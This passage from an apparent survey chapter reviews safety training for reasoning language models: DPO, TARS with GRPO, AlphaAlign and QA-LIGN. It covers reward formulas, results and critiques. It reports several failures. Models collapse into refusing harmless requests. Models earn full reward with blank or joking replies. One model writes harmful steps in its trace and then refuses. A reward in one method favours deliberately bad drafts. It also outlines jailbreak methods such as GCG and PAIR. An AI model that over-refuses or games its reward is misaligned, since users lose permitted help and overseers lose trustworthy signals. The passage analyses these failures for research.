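DPO can learn from any model's responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as an advantage, and it lets SaRO use text from GPT-4o. But pairs collected in advance stay the same while the policy changes, so they gradually stop resembling anything the policy would write.

Part of the problem is that the loss produces smaller updates on a pair as the model learns to separate its two responses. Let $\Delta = s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)$ be the margin that training has produced between them. The size of the next update on that pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. At the start $\Delta = 0$ and the factor is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 30, it is $\sigma(-3) \approx 0.047$, less than a tenth as large, so the pair now changes the model very little. Meanwhile the model may have started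 to fail in a new way that no pair in the dataset penalises, such as writing a trace that mentions the flatmate's consent and then helping anyway.

A preference pair can also be a poor match for the model being trained from the start. Lowering the probability of a trace written by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model does little for a small Llama model that would never have written it. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) gives the statistical reason, which is that properly estimating the best policy requires preferences sampled from that policy. Responses from a very different source can therefore mislead the training. IPO's pairs fit better at first because they begin with the model's own failures, but they too go out of date unless the developer rebuilds them. R2D has a similar problem because its labels belong to steps written by a teacher,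 while at inference the model has to judge its own steps.

The usual remedy is to refresh the data. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, cites work in which repeatedly updated pairs beat a static set, and other work arguing that an offline method is effectively online if its data is constantly updated. In STAIR's ablation, three rounds of new pairs also beat a single round of training on all the prompts.

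Online DPO goes furthest by generating new pairs for every update. In the procedure described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the next pair. This reintroduces the reward model that standard DPO doesn't need, along with its errors. It also requires judging new responses throughout training, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) identifies as the main expense. A compromise is to generate a batch of pairs from a recent checkpoint and mix it with older data.

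Corrections take more work to update than scores do. SaRO would need GPT-4o to split and rewrite every new harmful trace. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using reinforcement learning. During training, a safety guard checks the policy's traces token by token. When it flags two tokens in a row as unsafe, the method cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores the opening. Later rollouts start from these stored openings, and the policy earns a reward of 1 if it still reaches a safe answer, so nobody has to write a better continuation. The store has a fixed size and discards its oldest entries first, so the model trains on its recent mistakes.

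## TARS and the light supervised start before GRPO

Reinforcement learning avoids stale preference pairs because the policy trains on responses it has just generated. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early open recipe of this kind, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), which was developed at Carnegie Mellon University and released in July 2025. TARS gives a small chat model a brief supervised start on reasoning traces, then trains it with GRPO on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers also trained on the same prompts with further SFT, with DPO, and with reinforcement learning but no traces. These comparisons test fairly directly whether reinforcement learning adds anything to imitation.

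### A warm start on imperfect traces

The base model is Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned but does not write long reasoning traces. For the warm start, the researchers took 1,000 harmful prompts from three existing safety datasets and collected four DeepSeek-R1 responses to each. Removing responses with empty traces left about 3,600. They ran SFT on these for three epochs at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

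TARS did not require its warm-start traces to be safe, whereas STAR-1 filtered its traces heavily. The warm start in TARS only has to teach the format and some useful habits, such as considering the law or the user's likely intent, because the reward in the next stage is supposed to favour good responses over bad ones.

One published sample shows how rough the model is at this point. A user asks what interest rate to charge on payday loans to maximise profit without breaking the law. The model writes a long, repetitive trace, puts the legal maximum at 36%, and then suggests charging 38% or 39%.

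### Mixed prompts and a split reward

The GRPO stage uses 2,000 prompts, of which a fraction $\lambda$ are harmful. The researchers trained five versions, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture has 1,000 harmful prompts, 500 ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback and 500 prompts from the easier part of OR-Bench. The OR-Bench prompts, which the researchers call ambiguous, sound risky but are harmless. One asks for a tutorial on setting up a parody account of a public figure that nobody could mistake for the figure's real account.

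The mixtures draw on 2,000 harmful prompts, 800 of which come from automated attacks on the warm-started model. The attack method, rainbow teaming, evolves prompts for every combination of ten risks and twelve styles, such as slang, role play and misspellings. The training therefore targets weaknesses that this model had before GRPO.

The policy generates eight rollouts for each prompt, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The KL coefficient is 0.001, the same as in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stages. Three epochs take 5 to 10 hours on four A6000 GPUs.

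The reward depends on whether the prompt comes from the harmful or the harmless set. For a harmful prompt, OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer from 0 to 1 in several categories, such as harassment and violence. If $m$ is the highest of these scores, the safety reward is

$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1, \\ 1 - m & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For a harmless or ambiguous prompt, GRM, an open reward model trained on general preferences, gives the answer a score $g$. The logistic function turns this into a task-completion reward between 0 and 1, $r_n = \sigma(g)$. A format check $r_f$ equals 1 if the response has the markers that open and close the trace, in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is $r_f \cdot r_s$ on harmful prompts and $r_f \cdot r_n$ on harmless ones.

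The table applies this to two prompts from the training data, with invented answers and scores:

| Prompt | Answer | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to steal people's wallets | Short refusal | $m = 0.02$ | 1 |
| | Refusal that mentions how pickpockets work | $m = 0.08$ | 1 |
| | Vague tips | $m = 0.45$ | 0.55 |
| | Detailed instructions | $m = 0.92$ | 0.08 |
| | Short refusal, closing marker missing | $m = 0.02$ | 0 |
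| Tutorial on a parody account | Useful tutorial | $g = 2.0$ | 0.88 |
| | Refusal | $g = -1.5$ | 0.18 |

Suppose the eight rollouts for the wallet prompt are five correctly formatted refusals, the vague tips, the detailed instructions and the refusal without a closing marker. The mean reward is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.41. The five correctly formatted refusals each get an advantage of +0.72, the vague tips get −0.37, the detailed instructions get −1.52 and the badly formatted refusal gets −1.72. Because the format check multiplies the reward, GRPO discourages a safe answer in the wrong format even more than a harmful answer in the right format.

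TARS includes the 0.1 tolerance to give the policy more freedom to explore. The tolerance also keeps tiny score differences from producing large advantages. Because GRPO scales by the standard deviation, a group split between scores of 0.01 and 0.02 would otherwise produce advantages as large as a group split between 0.1 and 0.9. The policy would then learn to write the blandest possible refusal, since, according to OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation, a refusal can still trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

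A graded score may also work better than a safety guard's yes-or-no label. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen3-8B to list possible harms before answering, then trained it with a very similar moderation reward. Its average harmfulness on a professional-ethics benchmark, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.22 with this reward and 1.62 when they replaced the moderation service with WildGuard, a binary safety guard. WildGuard detects harmful content better, so the researchers attribute the difference to the graded scores, which let GRPO rank answers that a binary label treats as equal. This is plausible, but the two scorers also differ in other ways.

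### The collapse into refusal

Early TARS runs used only harmful prompts and the safety reward. The reward quickly approached its maximum, and the responses became much shorter. The paper lists several ways to earn full reward on a request for a Molotov cocktail recipe, including a flat refusal, a blank response and the remark that cocktails are sweet. None of these requires reasoning, and the reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning trace, so the policy can shorten the trace without lowering its reward.

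The resulting model also refused harmless requests. Given an XSTest prompt about how to shoot a goal in football, it produced a short trace that raised the possibility of injuring another player and described even instructions for a video game as risky. It then refused. The researchers found that the traces shrank to the length of the shortest ones in the warm-start data. When that data included empty traces, the model stopped reasoning and only apologised, so it was important to remove them.

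Mixing in harmless prompts lowers the average reward for refusing everything. With the rewards in the table above and $\lambda = 0.5$, a policy that refuses everything averages $(1 + 0.18)/2 = 0.59$, while one that refuses only the harmful prompts averages $(1 + 0.88)/2 = 0.94$. To earn the higher reward, the policy has to tell from the prompt alone whether a request is harmful. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the two averages are 0.92 and 0.99, so there is much less to gain from telling the prompts apart. Consistent with this, the real models became safer, refused more harmless requests and wrote shorter traces as the share of harmful prompts increased.

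Even when training includes ordinary instructions, a policy can do well by refusing anything that sounds alarming. STAIR's training data left this gap, and TARS adds ambiguous prompts to close it. In an ablation, adding these prompts increased compliance with harmless requests at $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.7 and 0.9, while safety stayed about the same.

The $\lambda = 0.5$ model answers the football question at length but gives poor advice, recommending aiming for the top of the crossbar to improve accuracy. The over-refusal test would still count this answer as a success because it measures only whether the model refuses.

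The evidence for splitting the reward is weaker than the evidence for mixing the prompts. When the researchers also tried using GRM, the general preference model, to score the answers to harmful prompts, the resulting models had a similar trade-off between safety and compliance. The main benefit of separate rewards was a wider range of trade-offs, which lets a developer choose a safer model that refuses more often.

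InvThink suggests that penalising over-refusal is not enough to prevent it. With a safety reward alone, its Qwen3-8B model refused 36.1% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each refusal of a prompt the safety judge considered safe lowered that rate only to 32.0%.

The supervised stage may be part of the reason. In a separate experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B, Kim, Kim and colleagues found that SFT on refusal-only data made the model refuse 98% of safe XSTest prompts. InvThink samples four rollouts per prompt. If a model refuses a harmless prompt 98% of the time, all four rollouts will be refusals about 92% of the time ($0.98^4$), and a penalty applied equally to all four has no effect.

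### Reinforcement learning against more imitation

The researchers compared TARS with three other training methods, using the same prompts and about the same amount of compute:

- Further SFT trains the warm-started model on eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt, to match the eight rollouts in GRPO.
- DPO also starts from the warm-started model. The researchers ranked eight responses to each prompt with TARS's reward, formed four pairs, and added an SFT loss on the preferred responses.
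- Reinforcement learning without reasoning uses the same reward models and training settings as TARS, but the researchers removed the traces from both stages. Its warm start therefore uses answers alone, so it begins from a different checkpoint.

They trained a model with each method on each of the five mixtures, 20 models in total. To measure safety, they used the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and averaged the share of failed attacks over four attack methods: PAIR, PAP, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that, when added to the request, makes the model more likely to comply. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts automatically. They measured over-refusal by how often the models complied with the safe prompts in XSTest.

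TARS had the best trade-off between safety and compliance across the mixtures of training prompts. Reinforcement learning without reasoning beat SFT with reasoning, so in this setup the training method mattered more than the reasoning traces. Further SFT and DPO did little for safety, and changing the share of harmful prompts made little difference to either. SFT seemed to overfit to prompts like those in its training data.

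The supervised baseline may be weaker than it needed to be. Its learning rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$, ten times the rate of the warm start and three times the rate the researchers found too high for a warm start. In one alternative, they sampled 16 R1 responses per prompt, kept the eight with the highest TARS reward, and trained at both $10^{-4}$ and $3 \times 10^{-4}$. In another, they reused the harmful prompts from the warm start and trained for six epochs at $10^{-4}$. Neither made the model very safe. But they concluded that the learning rate affected SFT more than the choice of examples or the amount of compute did, and they report no further SFT at the lower warm-start rate.

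The data could also matter, because choosing the best eight of 16 responses does not help on a prompt where all 16 are poor, whereas STAR-1 discards such prompts. ReSA-SFT, whose training data includes harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, achieved both good safety and low over-refusal with supervised training alone. TARS is therefore good evidence that GRPO can beat SFT on unfiltered R1 traces, but it does not show how GRPO compares with the best supervised-only recipes.

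InvThink also reports better results with GRPO than with DPO. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO gave a harmfulness score of 1.43 and an average accuracy of 60% on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 1.53 and 55% for DPO. Both runs supposedly started from the same supervised model, but the GRPO figures are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for GRPO without a supervised stage, so it is unclear whether the comparison is fair.

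On HarmBench and XSTest, TARS also had a better trade-off than the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was slightly ahead of another 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful text. The released circuit-breaker models had been trained on XSTest, so the researchers retrained them without it. The retrained Mistral model often responded to harmless prompts with gibberish.

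### When the attack replaces the trace

Reinforcement learning without reasoning was safer than SFT with reasoning under PAIR but less safe under GCG, a difference that the average over four attacks does not show.

The likely explanation is the way GCG works on reasoning models. The attack needs a target text, and the researchers chose a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is how to", at the start of the trace. Targeting the final answer would have required optimising through a trace that can exceed 1,000 tokens, which would have taken too much compute. Even when the attack corrupts the trace, the model can still refuse in its answer, while a model without a trace writes only one response and has no later opportunity to refuse.

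In one published example, the attack prompt is a request for help disabling the GPS tracker on a rental scooter. The TARS model writes step-by-step instructions in its trace, then refuses in its answer. The evaluation covers only the text after the trace's closing marker, so this counts as a successful defence. Ignoring the trace is reasonable for a service that hides it, but anyone who runs an open model can read it. SaLT-DPO trains models not to produce a harmful trace followed by a safe answer.

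The researchers then checked how often the trace ended properly, and how safe the answers were when it did. These figures are for the $\lambda = 0.5$ models:

| Attack | Traces closed, TARS | Traces closed, SFT | Defended when closed, TARS | Defended when closed, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7% | 91.9% | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| PAIR | 99.9% | 94.8% | 94.5% | 73.0% |

With the trace intact, TARS was safer than SFT by about 10 points under GCG and 21 points under PAIR. But GCG broke the format of almost a third of TARS's responses, compared with 8% of SFT's. With the format broken, TARS defended 83.8% of the time and SFT 78.9%. If those two figures also come from GCG, as the context suggests, TARS defended about 90% of the time overall under that attack and SFT about 82%. These overall rates are a fairer comparison than the intact traces alone, because GCG may have broken the format on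 different prompts for each model.

Stronger attacks might do better against both. PAIR used an uncensored Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as both attacker and judge, and the method depends heavily on how inventive its attacker is. The researchers also suggest a GCG target that imitates the start of a reasoning trace leading to a harmful answer. This attack would leave the format intact and might be harder for the model to recover from.

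### General ability and adaptive reasoning

An appendix compares the $\lambda = 0.5$ models on GPQA, MATH500 and MMLU-Pro. The researchers sampled 10 to 20 responses per question and had GPT-4.1-mini check the answers. TARS did better than SFT and DPO on these tests. It also did better than the base model on GPQA and MATH500, but slightly worse on MMLU-Pro.

This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the safety tax because this model, like STAIR's base models, had no long-trace reasoning ability to lose. All the models also scored low compared with models trained for mathematics or science, and learning to write any kind of trace may have helped with mathematics. InvThink reports similar results on Qwen3-8B, with average accuracy of 61% before training, 61% after SFT on its traces and 63% after GRPO. These figures come from a single training run, and InvThink does not test long traces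 either, since its GRPO rollouts were at most 512 tokens long.

The "adaptive" in TARS's name refers to the claim that the model reasons longer when a request is less clear-cut. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should usually refuse, the $\lambda = 0.5$ model's traces averaged 290 tokens for hate speech and 457 for advice that calls for a qualified professional. Its answers differed much more in length, averaging 165 and 609 tokens respectively. The longer traces may therefore partly reflect planning for longer answers rather than more careful thought about safety. The paper gives no equivalent figures for the SFT or DPO models, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning caused the pattern.

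Kim, Tajwar and colleagues also examined whether the model separates harmful from harmless prompts before it reasons. They projected its internal representations of GCG attacks and safe XSTest prompts into two dimensions and measured the margin between the two groups. The *TARS* project page lists a margin of 2.21 for TARS, 1.45 for DPO, 1.03 for SFT and 0.88 for reinforcement learning without reasoning. The researchers suggest that this separation helps explain TARS's results. But reinforcement learning without reasoning had a better trade-off than SFT despite its smaller margin, so the margin does not consistently predict performance. A two-dimensional projection can also distort distances.

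### Light and heavy warm starts

The researchers first tried a heavier warm start, with six epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. The model learned to reason convincingly about safety, but its loss on held-out examples rose, a sign of overfitting. After GRPO, models trained from this checkpoint covered a narrower range of trade-offs and refused more harmless requests than those with the lighter start. A very light warm start, at $10^{-5}$, did even worse, so the model needs enough supervised training to learn this reasoning.

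Their explanation is exploration. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy already produces sometimes, and a model that has settled on one way of responding rarely tries anything else. To test this, they sampled eight responses to each harmless training prompt before GRPO and recorded the average reward and the highest:

| Warm-start learning rate | Average of 8 | Best of 8 | Trade-off after GRPO |
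|---|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.893 | 0.947 | Worst |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ (TARS) | 0.912 | 0.950 | Best |
| $1 \times 10^{-4}$, six epochs | 0.849 | 0.912 | Middle |

TARS has the highest best-of-8 score, which the researchers take as evidence of greater diversity. The other two rows fit this interpretation less well. The lightest start nearly matches TARS's best-of-8 score but has the worst final result. If diversity means the gap between the best and average responses, the heavy start is the most diverse, with a gap of 0.064 compared with 0.038 for TARS.

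The heavy start's poor scores could also have a simpler explanation. The warm-start data contains only harmful prompts, so longer training on it may make the model worse at answering harmless ones. GRPO would then begin from a more cautious model. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also changes the learning rate and the number of epochs together.

Work on mathematics provides much stronger evidence that too much SFT can limit later reinforcement learning. For *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. In one case, a model trained with eight epochs of SFT was more accurate than one trained with two epochs on the same data, but less accurate after GRPO. Similarly, training only on short examples often improved the supervised model but led to a worse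 final one.

Kang and colleagues also looked for measurements that a developer could take before running reinforcement learning. These included the loss on held-out examples and Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 samples is correct. When they varied the amount of data and the number of epochs for Llama-3-8B, ordinary accuracy after SFT had a rank correlation of 0.75 with accuracy after GRPO, compared with 0.94 for held-out loss and 0.95 for Pass@64.

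These results support the basic advice in TARS, with some qualifications. The rising held-out loss in TARS's heavy run is the same warning sign that Kang and colleagues found. Best-of-8 is a rough counterpart of Pass@64, but its much smaller sample makes it less sensitive to rare good responses, and it measures only helpfulness on harmless prompts. A closer equivalent for safety would be the chance that a large sample includes at least one safe and useful response to a difficult jailbreak.

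Kang and colleagues also found that less SFT is not always better. One epoch on a full dataset usually gave worse results than two epochs on half of it, both before and after GRPO. The best amount also varied with the model. For Qwen3-4B, repeated SFT improved accuracy at first but lowered the final accuracy after GRPO. The three epochs that worked for TARS may not suit another model. Some later safety recipes leave out safety traces entirely.

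### One small model and a proprietary judge

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues tested the recipe on a single base model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they had to teach to reason and to reason safely at the same time. A developer who starts from Qwen3 or a distilled R1 model already has a model that writes long traces, and instead needs to change how it handles harmful requests without damaging the rest of its behavior. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) includes SFT followed by GRPO among its baselines for Qwen3 models.

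All the safety tests use a single message. In a longer conversation, an attacker can start with innocent questions and gradually approach the harmful request, or split it into parts that each look harmless. TARS also trains on single prompts, so its training doesn't cover harmful requests that develop over several messages.

TARS is also less open than its published code, data and models suggest, because its safety reward depends on a moderation service that OpenAI runs. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and advises users who rely on the scores that they may need to recalibrate over time. If a researcher reruns TARS later, the same answer could therefore earn a different reward. The service's current categories cover harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but none is specific to disinformation or privacy, so a harmful answer of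 either kind could score below 0.1 and earn the full reward.

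## Rule-based rewards in AlphaAlign, QA-LIGN and SafeGRPO

TARS takes its safety reward from a classifier that OpenAI can change at any time. A developer can instead write down what a good response looks like and reward the model for matching the description. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) set out an early version of this idea in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They broke a simplified safety policy into statements that are true or false of a response, for example that it contains a short apology, criticises the user, or provides some of what the user asked for. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model. The ideal response depends on the request, and can be a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal for someone at risk of self-harm,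 or a full answer. In a human evaluation, the resulting model avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and over-refusal 97% of the time, compared with 100% and 85% for a model trained on human safety ratings. The rules needed only 518 human-labelled responses.

Three open recipes apply similar checks to models that reason before they answer. AlphaAlign searches each answer for stock refusal phrases. QA-LIGN has a judge model answer 167 questions about each response. SafeGRPO, designed for models that read images as well as text, compares labels in the reasoning trace with labels prepared in advance.

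### AlphaAlign's reward

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on prompts labelled harmful or benign, without safety traces or a warm start. A template around each prompt instructs the model to assess the request's safety inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. If the request seems unsafe, the model should reply with something like "Sorry, I can't comply".

The reward has two fixed checks. Let $V_f$ be 1 if the response has the required tags and 0 otherwise, and let $V_r$ be 1 if the answer contains a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. With weights $w_f$ and $w_a$, the safety reward is

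$$R_s = \begin{cases} w_f V_f + w_a V_r & \text{for a harmful prompt,} \\ w_f V_f - w_a V_r & \text{for a benign prompt.} \end{cases}$$

AlphaAlign also gives a helpfulness bonus on benign prompts. A learned reward model scores every answer in the group of rollouts, and AlphaAlign standardises these scores within the group, as GRPO does. An answer that is not a refusal gets its standardised score as a bonus if that score is above zero, and no bonus if it is below.

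The table shows the calculation for two invented groups of four answers, with both weights set to 1. The raw helpfulness scores for the benign prompt are 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 2.24.

| Prompt | Answer | Format | Refusal | Bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to forge a prescription | Refusal | 1 | +1 | none | 2 |
| | Refusal, reasoning tags missing | 0 | +1 | none | 1 |
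| | Advice on how to see a doctor cheaply | 1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| | Instructions for the forgery | 1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| How to burn calories | Detailed plan | 1 | 0 | 1.34 | 2.34 |
| | Short, sound tips | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| | Vague tips | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The floor on the bonus protects the safety signal, because without it the worst answer in a large group could receive a lower reward than a refusal. Unlike in TARS, where the format check multiplies the reward, here it adds to the reward, so a well-formatted harmful answer still receives some reward.

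AlphaAlign trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a second network's prediction of the reward as its baseline. Unlike GRPO, PPO can therefore learn from a group of identical rewards if they differ from that prediction.

### AlphaAlign's results

The researchers compared their method with three other training methods on three instruction-tuned models. Direct refusal is SFT on harmful prompts paired with stock refusals. SCoT, the closest here to a supervised-only recipe, is SFT on written safety reasoning. The third method is circuit breakers. The first two columns below give attack success on WildGuardTest, a collection of plain and adversarial prompts, and on PAIR. The last column gives compliance with the harmless prompts in CoCoNot, which resemble requests that a model should decline.

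| Model and training | WildGuardTest | PAIR | CoCoNot compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 31.6% | 67.7% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, direct refusal | 18.5% | 11.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SCoT | 9.4% | 8.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaAlign | 6.4% | 4.6% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 14.0% | 10.8% | 88.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, direct refusal | 3.8% | 7.6% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SCoT | 11.3% | 0.8% | 76.8% |
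| Llama-3.2-3B, AlphaAlign | 2.4% | 0.6% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 27.1% | 44.4% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct refusal | 3.6% | 0.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SCoT | 2.5% | 0.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaAlign | 0.3% | 0.2% | 93.1% |

AlphaAlign was at least as safe as both supervised methods on every model, and it refused fewer harmless requests. Its compliance rate on these requests was 16 and 15 points higher than SCoT's on the two smaller models. Circuit breakers had even higher compliance rates with Llama (93.1%) and the larger Qwen model (98.9%). AlphaAlign reduced over-refusal on the 3-billion-parameter models but increased it slightly on the 7-billion-parameter one.

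Two features of the set-up favour AlphaAlign. The evaluation applies the refusal matcher used for the reward before it applies Llama Guard, so a model may pass the test because it learned to satisfy the matcher. The main results also do not list the original models with AlphaAlign's template separately, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from telling the model to think about safety and refuse.

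The effect on general ability was mixed. The paper describes gains in mathematical reasoning, but GSM8K accuracy rose only on the two Qwen models, by 4.4 and 2.9 points, and fell by 8.3 points on Llama. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 2.1 points. In head-to-head comparisons on AlpacaEval, each trained model beat its original version more often than it lost. Removing the helpfulness bonus lowered general ability without making the model safer, so the safety and helpfulness rewards do not seem to conflict much.

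Zhang and colleagues also argue that the training produces real safety reasoning. Under PAIR attacks, the training made words such as "illegal" more likely early in the response and words such as "here", which often open a compliant answer, less likely. Any model that follows a template asking for a safety assessment first would probably show the same shift, so this is weak evidence about the quality of the assessment.

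### Are 200 steps enough?

AlphaAlign reports that fewer than 200 steps of reinforcement learning are enough for substantial improvements, but its settings give a run of about 800 steps, with two passes through the data at 16 prompts per step. The researchers evaluated the model every ten steps and kept the best checkpoint. The training set has 3,000 harmful prompts, half of them rewritten to disguise the request, 3,000 benign instructions, and all 450 prompts from XSTest, so XSTest can't be used to test AlphaAlign for over-refusal.

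The claim is therefore that the curve flattens early, which is plausible because two hundred steps cover about 3,200 prompts and 25,600 rollouts, a lot of practice at a task with a yes-or-no reward. But the researchers do not specify which prompts they used to choose the checkpoint. If these overlapped with the benchmarks, the reported scores are somewhat optimistic, and a developer who stopped at step 200 might do worse.

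A reward that stops rising is also poor evidence that the model has learned the right thing. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked an ordinary safety training run and found that the reward was close to its maximum by about step 100, while over-refusal kept rising. They conclude that the model first associated refusal with the formatting markers around a prompt and then with alarming words, after which the reward varied too little for the model to learn anything more.

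At the end of training, their GRPO baseline on the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model defended against 99.9% of attacks and wrongly refused 74.3% of harmless prompts, averaged over three test sets. SFT defended against 90.2% and wrongly refused 48.7%. On the 14-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-4B, GRPO was safer than SFT and refused slightly fewer harmless prompts. It also preserved reasoning better than SFT on all three models. The SFT and GRPO runs used different prompts, so this is only a rough comparison of the two methods.

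AlphaAlign should have less of this problem because it penalises refusals of benign prompts from the start. When Liu and colleagues added harmless prompts that reuse the vocabulary of harmful ones, wrongful refusals on the 7-billion-parameter model fell to 28.7%. But most of AlphaAlign's benign prompts are everyday instructions from a general dataset, and only the safe prompts from XSTest were written to sound dangerous.

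### AlphaAlign on reasoning models

None of the models used to test AlphaAlign writes long reasoning traces. Sun and colleagues later applied the method to three distilled R1 models as a baseline for SAVeR², alongside supervised training on STAR-1. Llama Guard judged the WildJailbreak responses. The BSA benchmark scores the safety of the trace and the answer separately.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak, safe | BSA, safe answers | BSA, safe traces | AIME 2024 |
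|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 56.0% | 51.0% | 11.0% | 30.0% |
| 1.5B, STAR-1 SFT | 85.6% | 91.6% | 29.3% | 23.3% |
| 1.5B, AlphaAlign | 95.2% | 91.1% | 11.4% | 16.7% |
| 7B, untrained | 53.2% | 71.8% | 24.6% | 56.7% |
| 7B, STAR-1 SFT | 89.6% | 93.5% | 45.4% | 53.3% |
| 7B, AlphaAlign | 95.2% | 78.1% | 13.0% | 46.7% |
| 14B, untrained | 56.0% | 85.1% | 38.4% | 66.7% |
| 14B, STAR-1 SFT | 92.8% | 97.3% | 57.0% | 63.3% |
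| 14B, AlphaAlign | 95.6% | 97.1% | 15.1% | 56.7% |

AlphaAlign resisted the jailbreaks best of the three. Its answers also became safer on BSA, but its traces did not, and on the two larger models the traces became much less safe than before training. This is to be expected, because AlphaAlign's reward does not evaluate the trace. STAR-1 made both answers and traces safer.

AlphaAlign also lost more than STAR-1 on competition mathematics. Each of its three drops amounts to only three or four AIME problems, but all three were larger than STAR-1's. One possible cause is the cap of 2,048 tokens per sequence in AlphaAlign's original settings. That limit suits a chat model, but if Sun and colleagues kept it, it would have cut off much of a distilled R1 model's reasoning. They also had less reason to tune AlphaAlign, since they were testing it as a rival method.

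### QA-LIGN's 167 questions

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) replaces the phrase list with a rubric. It used two commercial language models to turn the principles of harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness into 167 questions, grouped under 40 narrower dimensions. Of these, 42 are yes-or-no gates and the rest are answered with a grade from A to F. Under "avoidance of physical harm", for instance, the gate asks whether the response avoids giving specific steps or tools for causing harm, and a graded question asks how effectively it guides the person to safer options.

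The model writes a draft, a short reflection and a revision. A judge model answers the questions for the draft and the revision separately, and three steps turn its answers into a score:

1. A dimension scores −1 if its gate fails. Otherwise it takes the worst of its grades, where A counts as 1, B as 0.5, C as 0.1, D as −0.5 and F as −1.
2. Each principle's score is the average of its dimensions.
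3. The score of the draft or revision is the lower of two numbers, the harmlessness score and the average of all three principles.

The third step is meant to stop a helpful but dangerous answer from scoring well, but it is weakened because harmlessness is an average over 14 dimensions. A response that fails one gate and earns top grades on the other 13 dimensions still gets a harmlessness score of $(13-1)/14 \approx 0.86$, though a dangerous answer would probably fail several gates at once.

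Let $R_1$ be the draft's score and $R_2$ the revision's. The final reward is $R_1 + R_2$ plus a bonus of $10(R_2 - R_1)$ if the revision is better, or minus a penalty of $R_1 - R_2$ if it is not. Collecting terms gives

$$R = \begin{cases} 11R_2 - 9R_1 & \text{if } R_2 > R_1, \\ 2R_2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A better draft therefore never raises the reward and usually lowers it. For example, if two revisions both score 0.6, the response with an unsafe draft at −0.4 receives a reward of 10.2, while the one with a good draft at 0.6 receives 1.2. Dineen and colleagues noticed that harmful drafts persisted after training and expected longer runs to remove them. But longer runs might entrench them, since the model gets the highest reward by writing something bad and then fixing it. Their safety tests evaluate only the revision.

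QA-LIGN starts from a version of Llama-3.1-8B already fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The same model serves as the judge, because safety-trained models often decline to grade harmful text. The warm start is one epoch of SFT on 500 examples, each with a draft, a reflection based on the rubric and a safe revision. This taught the model the format but very little safety. Attack success on AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, fell only from 91% to 81%, and on some other tests it rose. GRPO then ran for 100 steps on 1,600 harmful prompts.

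The baseline is DPO on harmful prompts from the same source. In each pair, the preferred response comes from Meta's safety-trained Llama and the rejected one from the uncensored model. The first two columns show average attack success, and the third shows how often the model refused harmless prompts.

| Training | Six safety benchmarks | HarmBench attacks | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 100 steps | 34.9% | 67.3% | 4.8% |
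| DPO, 800 steps | 18.4% | 43.0% | 6.5% |
| QA-LIGN, 100 steps | 18.7% | 51.8% | 0.7% |

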